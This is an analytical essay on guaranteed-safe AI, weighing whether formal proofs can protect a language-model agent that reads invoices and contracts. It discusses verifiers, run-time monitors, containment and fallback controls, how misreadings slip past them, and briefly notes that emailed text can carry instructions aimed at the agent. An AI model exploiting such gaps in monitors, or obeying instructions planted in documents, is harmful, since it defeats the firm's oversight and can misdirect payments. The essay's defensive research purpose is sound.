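# Natural-language inputs and the limits of formal guarantees for language-model agents

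## What a verified agent proves, and where text enters the proof

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may take an action only if a checking program has mathematically proved that the action meets a stated safety requirement. The idea comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program or circuit behaves as required instead of testing it on examples. Chip designers do this routinely, and researchers have built a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, with a proof of its correctness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and described its general shape. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work in this direction, and its *Funded projects* page lists the teams. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA,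 as saying that the science needed to rely on advanced systems would probably not arrive in time, and that controlling the damage was the next best thing.

Many of today's AI agents run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it. Such an agent learns what its user wants from a sentence or two, and about the world from emails, contracts and web pages. A formal proof, however, uses variables with definite values. Something has to convert the text into those values before the proof can begin, so the proof's guarantee is no more reliable than that conversion.

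### Three components and a proof

A world model is a mathematical description of the agent's environment that can be used to compute the effects of the agent's actions. A specification is a formal statement of what the agent must or must not do. A verifier is a program that checks an action or a plan against the specification and the world model. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe the classical arrangement in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. The verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it usually also gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker results, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

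*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses logic to explain why a proof differs from a long record of passed tests. "This program is safe" is a claim about every input and every number of steps. One bad run refutes it, but a list of good runs establishes it only if the list is complete. A finite proof avoids the need for a complete list by using an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. Each of these conditions concerns a single state or step, so the prover doesn't have to follow the runs one by one.

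The proof is still about a model. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, cites the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers could guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had a proof about the landing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposals that quotes Dickson at length, concedes that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect. It answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model assumes only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, everything proved from that bound holds as long as the temperature does stay below 50. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more.

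It is unclear how far this can go. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but adds that they "remain challenging to construct". The defence of guaranteed-safe AI recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but rules out chatbots because natural language is too open a domain to specify safety in. An agent that pays bills falls between these cases, because its actions are formally defined but nearly all its information about them comes from prose.

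### The Harlow invoice

A small firm's accounts department might use such an agent. A user types, "Pay the Harlow invoice if everything looks right." The agent has the contract with Harlow, the firm's filed copy of the invoice with any notes staff have added, and Harlow's web page, which gives bank details for payments. A parser is whatever turns text into formal variables or formulas, and is now usually a language model with checks around it. Here it produces a typed representation, which is a record whose fields have declared kinds that a program can check.

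| Field | Type | Value | Text behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| payee | account | account ending 0417 | invoice, web page |
| amount | money with currency | 4,200 pounds | invoice |
| due | date | 30 November 2026 | invoice |
| approved | yes/no | yes | a note on the filed invoice |

The firm has also written a rule that the agent may pay only if *approved* is yes, the amount is within the contract limit (5,000 pounds per invoice, according to the parser's reading of the contract), and the payee is the account listed for Harlow in the firm's supplier register. This rule is the specification, which stands in for the user's phrase "if everything looks right". The verifier checks the record against the rule, finds that all three conditions hold, and allows the payment.

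We can prove, as an invariant of this arrangement, that every payment so far was made on a record that satisfied the rule. This holds before the first payment, and every step preserves it, provided the agent can pay only through the verifier. However, the invariant refers only to records, not to debts, signatures or Harlow.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want). A natural-language requirement interpreted by a black-box AI is level 2, and a hand-written formal rule for a limited property is level 3. The firm's rule resembles level 3, but the parser determines what the term *approved* means. That brings the rule closer to level 4, where a logical formula uses neural components to connect human concepts to real states of affairs.

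### The condition that the verifier leaves unchecked

Write x for the text the agent reads and g(x) for the record that the parser makes of it. A record fits many possible states of the world, since it fixes a few facts and leaves everything else open. Write γ(g(x)) for the set of all world states that the record describes: here, every state in which the firm owes Harlow 4,200 pounds by 30 November, payable to the account ending 0417, and has approved the payment. Let s be the actual state of the world, and let φ(s, a) mean that action a obeys the rule in state s. The verifier establishes

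φ(s′, a) for every s′ in γ(g(x)).

What the firm wants is φ(s, a), the same statement about the one state it is really in. That follows if

s ∈ γ(g(x)),

that is, if the real state is among those that the record describes. So the argument has two premises, and the verifier proves one of them. It cannot check the other, because it receives the record, the action and the rule, and s is not among its inputs.

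Suppose Harlow's billing office stamps "Approved" on each invoice before sending it, to mark an internal check, and nobody at the firm has signed anything. The parser mistakes the stamp for the firm's approval and sets the field to yes. The record is well formed, the rule holds on it, and every line of the proof is valid. But the firm has not approved the invoice, so the real state s lies outside γ(g(x)) and the payment breaks the rule.

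A more cautious parser could make the set larger. If it returned "unknown" for *approved*, γ(g(x)) would contain both states with approval and states without it, including the real one. The verifier would have to show that the payment is acceptable in all of these states, so it would reject the payment. This is sound overapproximation applied to reading. The drawback is that a record that leaves every field open always describes the real state but never allows an invoice to be paid.

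The formal definition in the appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* can represent text as observations. The agent's policy, the function that chooses its actions, receives only observations, while the world model takes a state and an action and returns possible next states with their observations. For the accounts agent, the observations are documents. Its world model would therefore have to describe which invoices, in what wording and with what stamps, might reach the firm for each true state of its debts, which amounts to a mathematical model of how people write. An easier design uses a parser to turn each document into a record and starts the proof from that record, but the proof must then assume that s ∈ γ(g(x)).

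Better modelling of later steps does not remove the assumption that the initial description fits the real state. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be sound abstractions, simplified models in which each step allows for whatever the real system could do at that step. If the real state fits the description now, a sound abstraction ensures that it still fits after the next step, but the initial fit has to be established separately. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about planning. Once a verified program reproduces the rules of an environment exactly, any remaining error is in the specification or in perception. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, and cites work in which a learned model comes with a measurable abstraction error. That helps, because an error rate measured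 over many cases could enter the guarantee as a probability of misreading, but the firm still can't tell from that rate whether the Harlow record was misread.

Proponents also recommend a run-time monitor, a program that watches incoming data for signs that the world model is wrong and hands control to a safe fallback when it finds them. But if the monitor gets its data from the same parser, it won't detect a consistent misreading, because the data will look normal.

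Kang and Kim list four assumptions that a safety proof depends on even after a verifier has accepted it. The verifier must be sound, meaning that it never accepts what it should reject. Its underlying mathematical theory must be consistent. The definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. The first two are mathematical claims, which one can at least work on with more mathematics. Kang and Kim treat the last two as questions of another kind, and note that an adversary will test the model's match with the deployed system while that system is running. Whether the agent reads the invoice correctly is part of whether the model matches the system.

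Some clauses of the firm's rule depend more on the parser than others. The verifier compares the account named in the payment order with a database entry. Both are already formal, so if the parser garbles the account number, the verifier blocks the payment. The parser extracted the limit from the contract, but an employee could remove that dependence by typing the limit in once. *Approved* depends entirely on reading text as long as approvals are recorded as notes on documents. *Containment Verification* (2026) shows how much can be guaranteed for clauses of the first kind. Its machine-checked proof shows that a boundary policy holds whatever typed action the AI model proposes, so nobody has to trust the model, its prompts or its training. Users must still trust, among other things, the policy itself and the assumption that every real external effect passes through the modelled interface.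 Such a guarantee holds despite any misreading, provided the policy can be stated without referring to what the documents say. This is possible for "Never send more than 5,000 pounds in one payment" but not for "Pay only what the firm owes". The firm's rule omits the latter requirement, so if the parser misreads an invoice for 2,400 pounds as 4,200, the payment passes all three tests and really does satisfy them, but the firm overpays by 1,800 pounds.

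### Three links between the words and the world

"The agent misread the text" covers failures of quite different kinds, and they call for different evidence.

One link runs from what the user said to what the user wants. "If everything looks right" became three tests, but the user may also have meant that someone should confirm that Harlow had done the work. The defence of guaranteed-safe AI calls this the intent-specification gap and answers that most approaches to AI safety face it too, while people can at least inspect a formal specification. That reply is fair for a rule that a firm drafts once and reviews, but weaker for an instruction typed in a hurry, whose formal version nobody may ever look at. Only the user can settle whether this link holds. The condition s ∈ γ(g(x)) does not test it, because the rule can be wrong even when every field in the record is true.

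The next link is from a document to what it says. The billing-office stamp broke this link. A parser would also break it by mistaking the invoice date for the due date, or by missing an amendment that cut the contract limit to 4,000 pounds. A competent person with the same papers could usually point out such mistakes.

The remaining link is between what a document says and what is true. Harlow may have billed for sixty hours and worked forty, or a thief may have changed the bank details on the web page. Even a perfect reader would copy the falsehood into the record. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the document, such as a timesheet, a phone call or an older record of the account. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, warns that errors in observations can spread into unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself. For example,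 if a firm adds each account it pays to its list of known suppliers, one false page would leave the thief's account approved for future payments.

A misreading of the document or a falsehood in it can put s outside γ(g(x)). The verifier cannot distinguish the two errors, because in both cases it has a well-formed record that satisfies the rule.

### The perception gap in images

The perception gap is the absence of a formal definition of when an input has been correctly turned into model variables. Engineers first met this problem with cameras, and critics and proponents of guaranteed-safe AI disagree about whether text has the same gap. The standard example for images is pedestrian detection. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a function that takes the pixels of a camera image and returns whether the image contains a pedestrian. Verifying this function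 requires a specification, and the natural attempt defines a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. That definition excludes a person in a wheelchair. It also relies on "leg", "torso" and "head", which nobody has completely defined in terms of pixels either. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the view that a complete specification of what a car should perceive may be impossible in an open environment.

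Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding the need to define a human being by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. Similarly, the check against the supplier register does not require reading the invoice. The 2018 analysis takes the same approach, since sensors and ordinary programming can detect obstacles, but notes that it fails when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and it matters which one is the pedestrian.

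## The argument that reading is a perception problem

If a car must know which of two obstacles is the pedestrian, its safety depends on a component whose correctness nobody can define. A critic of guaranteed-safe AI can say the same of the accounts agent, which must know whether somebody at the firm approved the Harlow invoice. In numbered form, the argument is:

1. A proof about an agent's actions protects people only if the variables in it have values that fit the world.
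2. Nobody can write down, as a formula over pixels or other raw inputs, when a perception component has set those values correctly.
3. Nobody can do so for a component that reads text either.
4. So when an agent gets its values by reading, any guarantee that depends on them rests on a component that nobody has verified.

No critic states the whole argument. Seshia and colleagues come closest, with one sentence about language in a paper mostly about cars. The other parts of the argument come from people writing about physics, DNA or chatbots. Some of its premises have much better support than others.

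### Getting the starting values right

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a guarantee about the world requires initial conditions as well as a formal model. Initial conditions are the facts about the present from which the model computes what happens next. They must be "sufficiently detailed and complete", in a phrase of Dickson's that Nora Ammann, a proponent, quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson had biology in mind. He thinks that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, and that nobody can measure a body in enough detail to start the simulation.

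This supports the first premise, but Dickson's reason for pessimism doesn't apply to accounts. The Harlow payment depends on a few facts, and the problem is that the firm learns one of them, the approval, from a note on a document.

Proponents accept the premise too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone must infer from data. They want that inference to be conservative and to allow for uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. They say this in a footnote, and Dickson objects that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. Yu gives the matter more prominence by making data and observations the first of the survey's six stages.

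Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a broader complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a widely used library for testing programs and says he likes formal verification. But he sees a substantial difficulty in each of the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because its builders must now convince him that it matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

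Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the Harlow record, the assumption that somebody at the firm approved the invoice is a named field that an auditor can look up, whereas an agent working without a record might never state it. The assumption could still be false even though it is recorded.

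### From pedestrians to approvals

Seshia and colleagues provide the best support for the second premise. Their example is an emergency braking system in which a neural network finds objects in camera images and a controller applies the brakes. To prove the network correct in the classical sense, an engineer would have to formally define every type of road user, which Seshia and colleagues call "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

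The lack of a definition also undermines the proof of the whole system. Engineers usually verify large systems in parts. Each part has a contract, which states what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and the contracts together imply the property that the whole system should have. A component that nobody can specify has no full contract, so the property can't be proved this way. Machine-learning engineers often use labelled examples as a substitute, but marking the pedestrians in ten thousand images doesn't define the right answer for the next image the camera takes until someone labels it too.

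Extending the argument from images to text has much less support. Seshia and colleagues write that "similar problems arise" for other tasks involving perception and communication, and name natural language processing as an example, but they don't argue for the claim. The sentence is also missing from their October 2017 version, which says only that specifying a component may be impossible if its task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) describes machine perception with a triangle loosely based on the semiotic triangle, which linguists use to relate a word, a concept and the thing the word stands for. This suggests that perception and language pose problems with a similar structure, but it does not establish that they are equally hard.

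Let R(x, r) mean that the record r correctly states the content of the document x. To verify a parser g, one would prove R(x, g(x)) for every document x that might arrive, which requires first writing R as a formula over strings of characters. For the field *approved*, a first attempt might require a staff member's note containing the word "approved". The note "Approved once the second batch arrives" satisfies that formula although the approval is conditional, and "Fine by me, go ahead" fails it although it gives approval. One could add clauses about conditions and other ways of agreeing, but each clause brings in terms such as "condition" and "agree" that need their own definitions. The same problem arose with "leg" and "torso" in the definition of a pedestrian. Writing the parser by hand instead of using a neural network doesn't help, because there is still no formal standard for judging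 its output.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, so a program that decides R might not have to be a perfect reader, and the difficulty of reading doesn't prove that R is impossible to write. A computer can multiply two large primes in almost no time, but recovering them from their product can be infeasible. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, bases his proposals on this difference, in which an untrusted AI supplies a solution with a proof that it meets a formal requirement, and a small trusted program checks the proof.

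The third premise would be false if reading allowed a similar shortcut, and parts of reading do. When the parser returns 4,200 pounds, a simple program can check that the figure appears in the invoice. This check catches an invented amount, but not last year's total taken from the same page. The third premise is therefore plausible for a complete criterion of correct reading but false for many partial ones. The comparison with pixels may also be limited, because text reaches the parser as exact characters that people chose in order to be understood.

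### How proponents answer

Ammann's main reply to Dickson is that a sound overapproximation does not need complete initial conditions. For a virus, for example, one would take every protein it codes for and every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. This would not require simulating a body. If no pair could let the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts this drawback.

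This is a good answer to Dickson's example, although her own post says the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. It does not yet answer the argument about reading, because a DNA sequence reaches the checker as a string written in a four-letter alphabet, and no one has to interpret what its author meant. The generous allowances in Ammann's test concern what the proteins do.

The cautious parser that returns "unknown" for *approved* applies the same idea to the Harlow invoice by keeping every reading the document could support. This works only if the correct reading is among those kept, and proving that it always is requires a standard of correct reading. Keeping the correct reading is a weaker requirement than picking it out every time, but it still applies to the same component, which has no specification.

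One could avoid this problem by allowing for every possible behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour nondeterministically, so that the world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier must approve the plan for all of them. For people who write notes on invoices, the widest such set would include every possible note, true or false, and the agent could never pay, as with the record that leaves every field open. Seshia and colleagues warn of a similar problem in driving, where purely nondeterministic models allow so many possibilities that the verifier reports endless failures that would never occur.

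Hatfield-Dodds goes further. In a reply to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative. That is too strong for payments in general, since comparing an account with the supplier register is sound with respect to the register and rules out many accounts. His case is better for fields like *approved*, at least until somebody shows which readings of those fields to keep.

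He also accuses the advocates of inconsistency. He says they argue that the programme is feasible by restricting it to closed, well-understood domains and leaving out natural language, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He admits that different people often make the two claims, which weakens the charge. The practical difficulty remains, because an agent built on a language model is a current AI system that learns most of what it knows through natural language.

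In her remark about chatbots, Ammann doubts whether anyone can specify safe output in so open a domain. The remark seems to concede his point, but critics could easily make too much of it. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of specification with a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and "harm" has disputed borderline cases. If the rule instead forbids advice that the system *believes* to be harmful, someone needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

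The accounts agent has no such problem with its output, which is a payment order that a short rule can check. Its difficulty is with what it reads. A telephone service that accepted only button presses and answered in free speech would instead have difficulty with its output. So Ammann has not conceded that reading is hopeless, though her reason might also apply to reading, since people can word an invoice or an approval in endless ways too.

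She also thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people, when those actions don't average out over a large population. This limit applies more closely to the accounts agent, which has to judge whether one particular clerk meant a note as approval.

Omohundro is more confident about text itself. In reply to Dickson, he pointed to autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural language into a formal language. He predicted that AI systems would rapidly turn all scientific and engineering knowledge, including manuals and design documents, into precise formal models. In his example, engineers would encode their rules for bridge design in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and an AI system would supply a proof that its bridge follows those rules. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer.

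The proof would establish that the bridge follows the Lean rules, but the proof checker cannot determine whether those rules are a correct translation of the manual. Omohundro's case is still strong for manuals, because people can check one translation of one book without a general theory of correct reading. A panel of engineers could go through the formal rules line by line, correct them and use them for years. The firm can do the same with its payment rule. It can't practically do this for every invoice, email and web page that the agent reads in a day, and having its staff read them all would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

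### What would refute the argument

A proponent could refute the third premise with a checkable criterion of correct reading, such as a program that takes a document and a record and never accepts a wrong pair. The program could reject many correct pairs and still be useful. Seshia and colleagues describe a tool for testing vision that suggests a partial solution. They start from a description of a scene, such as the positions of the cars, and use a renderer to turn it into an image, so they already know the correct answer for that image.

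The same can be done with invoices. A program h writes an invoice from a record r, and the parser g must satisfy g(h(r)) = r. This criterion is exact for documents generated this way. If Harlow and the firm agreed on a fixed template and Harlow sent nothing else, an engineer might even prove that the parser recovers every record, and the premise would fail for that trade. Such a proof would not extend to free prose, because the generated documents contain only the wordings that h's programmers anticipated. If they didn't think of a supplier that stamps its own invoices "Approved", a parser could pass every test and still misread Harlow's.

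The other way to refute the argument is to find a guarantee that holds even when the agent misreads its input. Such a guarantee would undercut the conclusion even if all the premises about reading were true. Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines has this form. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, so the machine would not have to work out which ones are dangerous. A gatekeeper would block every other sequence, regardless of what the AI that ordered it had read or how it had interpreted what it read.

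Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design for cases where no such list exists. It pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. Engineers prove that the system stays where the simpler controller can still bring it back to safety, and that the simpler controller takes over before the system leaves that region. They don't have to prove that the advanced controller will always keep the system safe.

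The firm could hold each of the accounts agent's payments for two days, during which an employee can cancel it. A verifier can prove that no money leaves early, however badly the parser misreads its input, but the firm still depends on someone noticing the mistake within the two days. The firm could also limit the agent to one payment a day of at most 5,000 pounds, so thirty days of continuous misreading would cost no more than 150,000 pounds.

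These guarantees are real, and the argument from perception does not apply to them. To refute the argument where the requirement is "Pay only what the firm owes", a proponent of formal guarantees would need one that holds when the firm's only evidence of the debt is a contract, an invoice and a few emails.

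## Whether words are easier to ground than pixels

Contracts, invoices and emails have an advantage over camera images as evidence because people wrote them to convey something. Grounding is the link between a formal symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. A program that receives pixels has to build that link from measurements of light, but people have already attached the words "30 November" to a day. A proponent of guaranteed-safe AI can use this difference to argue against comparing reading to seeing. The comparison fails for some properties of text and holds for others.

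### What text has that pixels lack

The characters of an email reach the parser exactly. If the email contains "0417", no fog or glare can turn the 7 into a 1. (A scanned invoice is still an image until character-recognition software has converted it, so the advantage begins only after that step.)

Because characters are exact, people can define rules for text that a program can check. For example, an international bank account number, or IBAN, includes two check digits. To test an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. Misreading a single digit changes the number by d × 10ᵏ, where d is between 1 and 9. Since 97 is a prime that divides no such number, the remainder changes and the check always fails. This proves that the check catches any single misread digit, and no one has a comparable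 proof for recognizing pedestrians in images. However, the check detects only copying errors, so it also accepts a valid account number that belongs to a thief.

Dates work by convention too, and a contract can create its own conventions. If it defines "Business Day" as a day on which London banks are open, a published calendar shows whether a given date is one.

Grammar also helps. A reader who knows "approved" and "up to 4,000 pounds" can work out "approved up to 4,000 pounds" without having met the phrase before, because the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Linguists call this compositionality. No comparable rule assigns meanings to individual pixels and combines them. But composition yields a literal meaning, which may not be what the writer meant. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, had a chatbot rephrase questions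 from medical forums. Given "Where did my period go??", it offered "I seem to have misplaced my period", which matches the original wording fairly well but loses the medical question.

In such a case, the reader can sometimes ask the author what they meant. For example, the firm can phone the clerk who wrote a note on the Harlow invoice. This isn't possible with a photograph of a street, because no author's intention decides what is in it.

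### Where the advantage stops

The word "Approved" records the firm's consent when a manager writes it, but it records Harlow's internal check when Harlow's billing office stamps it. A program that looks only at the characters can't tell which is meant, even if it reads them exactly, because the meaning depends on who produced the word and why.

General terms bring a different difficulty. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out that people can use a word such as "cat" without trouble for centuries and still not know whether it applies to a cat that grows to a gigantic size. He called this open texture. It differs from ordinary vagueness because the word may have caused no disputes before the strange case arose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller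 skates or a toy car. His critic Lon Fuller asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, so Fuller's example suggests that even easy cases depend on what the rule is for.

*Approved* also has open texture. A manager might reply to the invoice with a thumbs-up emoji, or approve it in the morning and resign at noon. If the firm hasn't decided whether these count as approval, the field has no correct value for a parser to find. Words are no easier to ground than pixels in this respect, since it is similarly unclear whether "pedestrian" includes a person on a scooter.

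Deceiving an agent is easier through text than through images. An attacker usually has to alter a physical scene to fool a camera, but anyone who can email the firm chooses every character of the message, including any meant to work as instructions to the agent.

### Whether the parser has to understand

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) raises a more general doubt about symbols. It compares a purely formal system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese. Harnad defines a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules about their shapes and that people can interpret systematically as a whole. The firm's verifier fits this definition because it compares one "yes" with another and would work just as well if the firm renamed *approved* "field 4".

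Harnad proposes grounding words in the senses. Learned detectors pick out the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, "horse" becomes the name of that category, and combinations of such names give further words their meaning. On this view, words can't be easier to ground than pixels, because the basic words depend on a solution to the perceptual problem. The argument is good for "horse" but weak for "account". A bank account is an entry in a bank's records, and the bank issued the number that picks it out, so identifying the account doesn't require recognising anything by sight.

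In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument against language models. They treat meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and argue that a system that learns from expressions alone cannot learn it. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable that connects two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

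One reply is that patterns in text are evidence about the world, because people produced them while dealing with the world. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. If snark is almost always present when gavagai is, then "gavagai" probably means rabbit. Another reply, from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, is that a model's words may refer to things because of how a community of speakers uses those words, even if the model has had no contact with the things.

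*On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is grounded with an audit for a stated task, setting and range of disturbances. The audit tests whether single words keep their meanings, whether whole interpretations match the intended ones, whether typos and paraphrases cause only small changes, and whether the system copes with new combinations of familiar parts. It also examines why the system gets things right and whether the mechanism is really its own. Quigley and Maynard conclude that language models match intended meanings and resist small disturbances on linguistic tasks, but that success at tasks in the world has not shaped the models' internal states unless they have interacted with the world.

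The accounts agent can do without an answer to most of this. It needs s ∈ γ(g(x)), the condition that the firm's real situation is among those the record describes. A lookup table of five hundred common notes would set *approved* correctly for the notes it contains, without understanding them. Even a clerk with perfect English could mistake Harlow's stamp for the firm's approval. Quigley and Maynard's requirement that the mechanism be the system's own matters even less here. They call outside help cheating, like consulting a translator while trying to converse in Klingon. But a firm that wants to pay the right account should use as much outside help as it can, including the supplier register.

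Bender and Koller's argument still helps the firm predict where a parser will fail, namely in situations unlike those in its training text. A single accuracy figure won't show this because, as Quigley and Maynard note, it measures success under one set of test conditions. Armstrong recommends asking what a symbol tracks and in which contexts. If two people estimate how many others are in a room, we trust the one who is in the room. In the same way, "approved" deserves more trust from a manager's login than from a supplier's PDF.

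### Why distance works for images and fails for sentences

An engineer would like to prove that harmless changes in the input never change the parser's output. For images there is a standard way to do this. Take an image x̂ and a small number ε, and consider every image whose pixels each differ from those of x̂ by at most ε:

B(x̂, ε) = {x : ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}.

The double bars denote the size of the difference, which here means the largest change to any one pixel. The set contains far too many images to test one by one, so a verification tool computes bounds on the network's output over the whole set and tries to show that the label never changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task, which consists of a network that classifies handwritten digits, one image, a value of ε and a time limit.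 A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

Such a proof shows that the label is constant. To conclude that the label is also correct, we must assume that it was right for x̂ and that no change of size ε alters what the image shows. The second assumption is reasonable for small ε, since an image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian when every pixel gets one per cent brighter.

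Sentences have no comparable measure. Suppose we measure the distance between two notes by how many words we must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. "The invoice is approved" is one word away from "The invoice is not approved", which means the opposite. It is five words away from "Go ahead and pay Harlow", which shares none of its words but has the same effect. A radius large enough to include the paraphrase therefore also includes the negation. A proof that the parser keeps *approved* at yes for every note within one word of the original would also prove that it outputs yes for "The invoice is not approved".

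The exactness of characters, an advantage for account numbers, makes language systems hard to verify. *NLP Verification* points out that earlier verification methods treat images as points in a continuous space where every point is a valid image, while sentences are separate items with nothing between them. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) likewise attributes this difficulty to the lack of manageable neighbourhoods around a sequence of words.

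In work that Casadio and colleagues survey, Jia and colleagues define the allowed changes to a sentence by a list of substitutes for each word instead of by a distance. With five substitutes per word, a twenty-word sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Interval bound propagation covers them all in one pass by carrying a lower and an upper limit through each layer of the network. The limits grow looser at every layer, and in networks of more than about ten layers they are usually too loose to prove anything of interest. The listed substitutes can also be wrong for the task, since replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

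A different technique, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the model's outputs. It scales to networks with a billion parameters, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability and covers only the kinds of change its designers chose.

Welbl and colleagues, whom the survey also covers, instead verified the property that a model should not become more confident when someone deletes words from its input. Such a check could expose a parser that ignores "not".

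### Certified regions and the sentences inside them

The remaining approach moves the problem into an embedding space. An embedding is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a sentence into a list of numbers and ideally puts sentences with similar meanings close together. A classifier then uses these numbers to label the sentence. An engineer can define a region in this space and prove that the classifier gives every point in it the same label, much as for images. But most points in the region don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can run the embedding backwards to list the sentences that fall inside. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap and set out to measure it.

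Casadio and colleagues used two collections of questions, one with 6,800 queries, many of which ask whether the user is talking to a robot, and one with 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. A small classifier had to recognise the questions about robots or medicine, so that a chatbot could disclose that it is a machine or decline to give medical advice. The researchers drew a region around each relevant question and ran a verifier called ERAN on the classifier. They also generated variants of the questions, with changes such as typos and word edits, and counted how many landed inside the regions.

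| Region around each question | Regions verified: robot, medical | Variants inside a region: robot, medical |
|---|---|---|
| cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67%, 97.86% | 1.95%, 0.09% |
| cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00%, 5.00% | 38.47%, 28.49% |
| box drawn around edited versions | 1.80%, 50.09% | 47.67%, 28.74% |

Because the cubes are so small, a high pass rate can make the classifier look safer against rewording than has been proved. Nearly 98% of the medical cubes passed, but only 10 of the 11,209 medical variants fell inside any cube, so the proof covered almost no rewording.

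Boxes that enclose edited versions of a question do better. Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier to resist changes within such boxes and used a more precise verifier, which raised the verified share from 1.80% to 45.12% for the robot questions and from 50.09% to 82.24% for the medical ones. In a later experiment with a wider mix of edits, the boxes that passed verification contained 21.65% of the robot variants and 70.6% of the medical ones. This is progress, but the same kinds of edit produced both the boxes and the variants, so the percentages don't estimate how much of what users type would fall inside the boxes.

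A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues looked for these using variants of questions from the opposite class, and found them in at most 3 of 3,400 robot boxes and in none of the medical ones. This is encouraging, but they searched only samples, which does not prove that the other boxes contain no such sentences.

The edits themselves are a weaker point. Two people judged whether edited sentences deserved the same label as the originals. For robot questions that a chatbot had rephrased, they said yes in 78% and 70% of cases, and overall they often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label. An automatic filter was much less strict. It kept any edit whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original's, where 1 means the two embeddings point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. It removed only 131 of 17,340 word-level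 edits to relevant robot questions, although negation was one of the six kinds of edit.

Negation did little harm there, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about the same thing. Casadio and colleagues left negation out for the medical questions, since "no pain when straightening knee" may need a different label from "pain when straightening knee". Whether an edit is harmless depends on the predicate, the yes-or-no property the classifier has to decide, and for *approved*, negation is about the most harmful edit possible.

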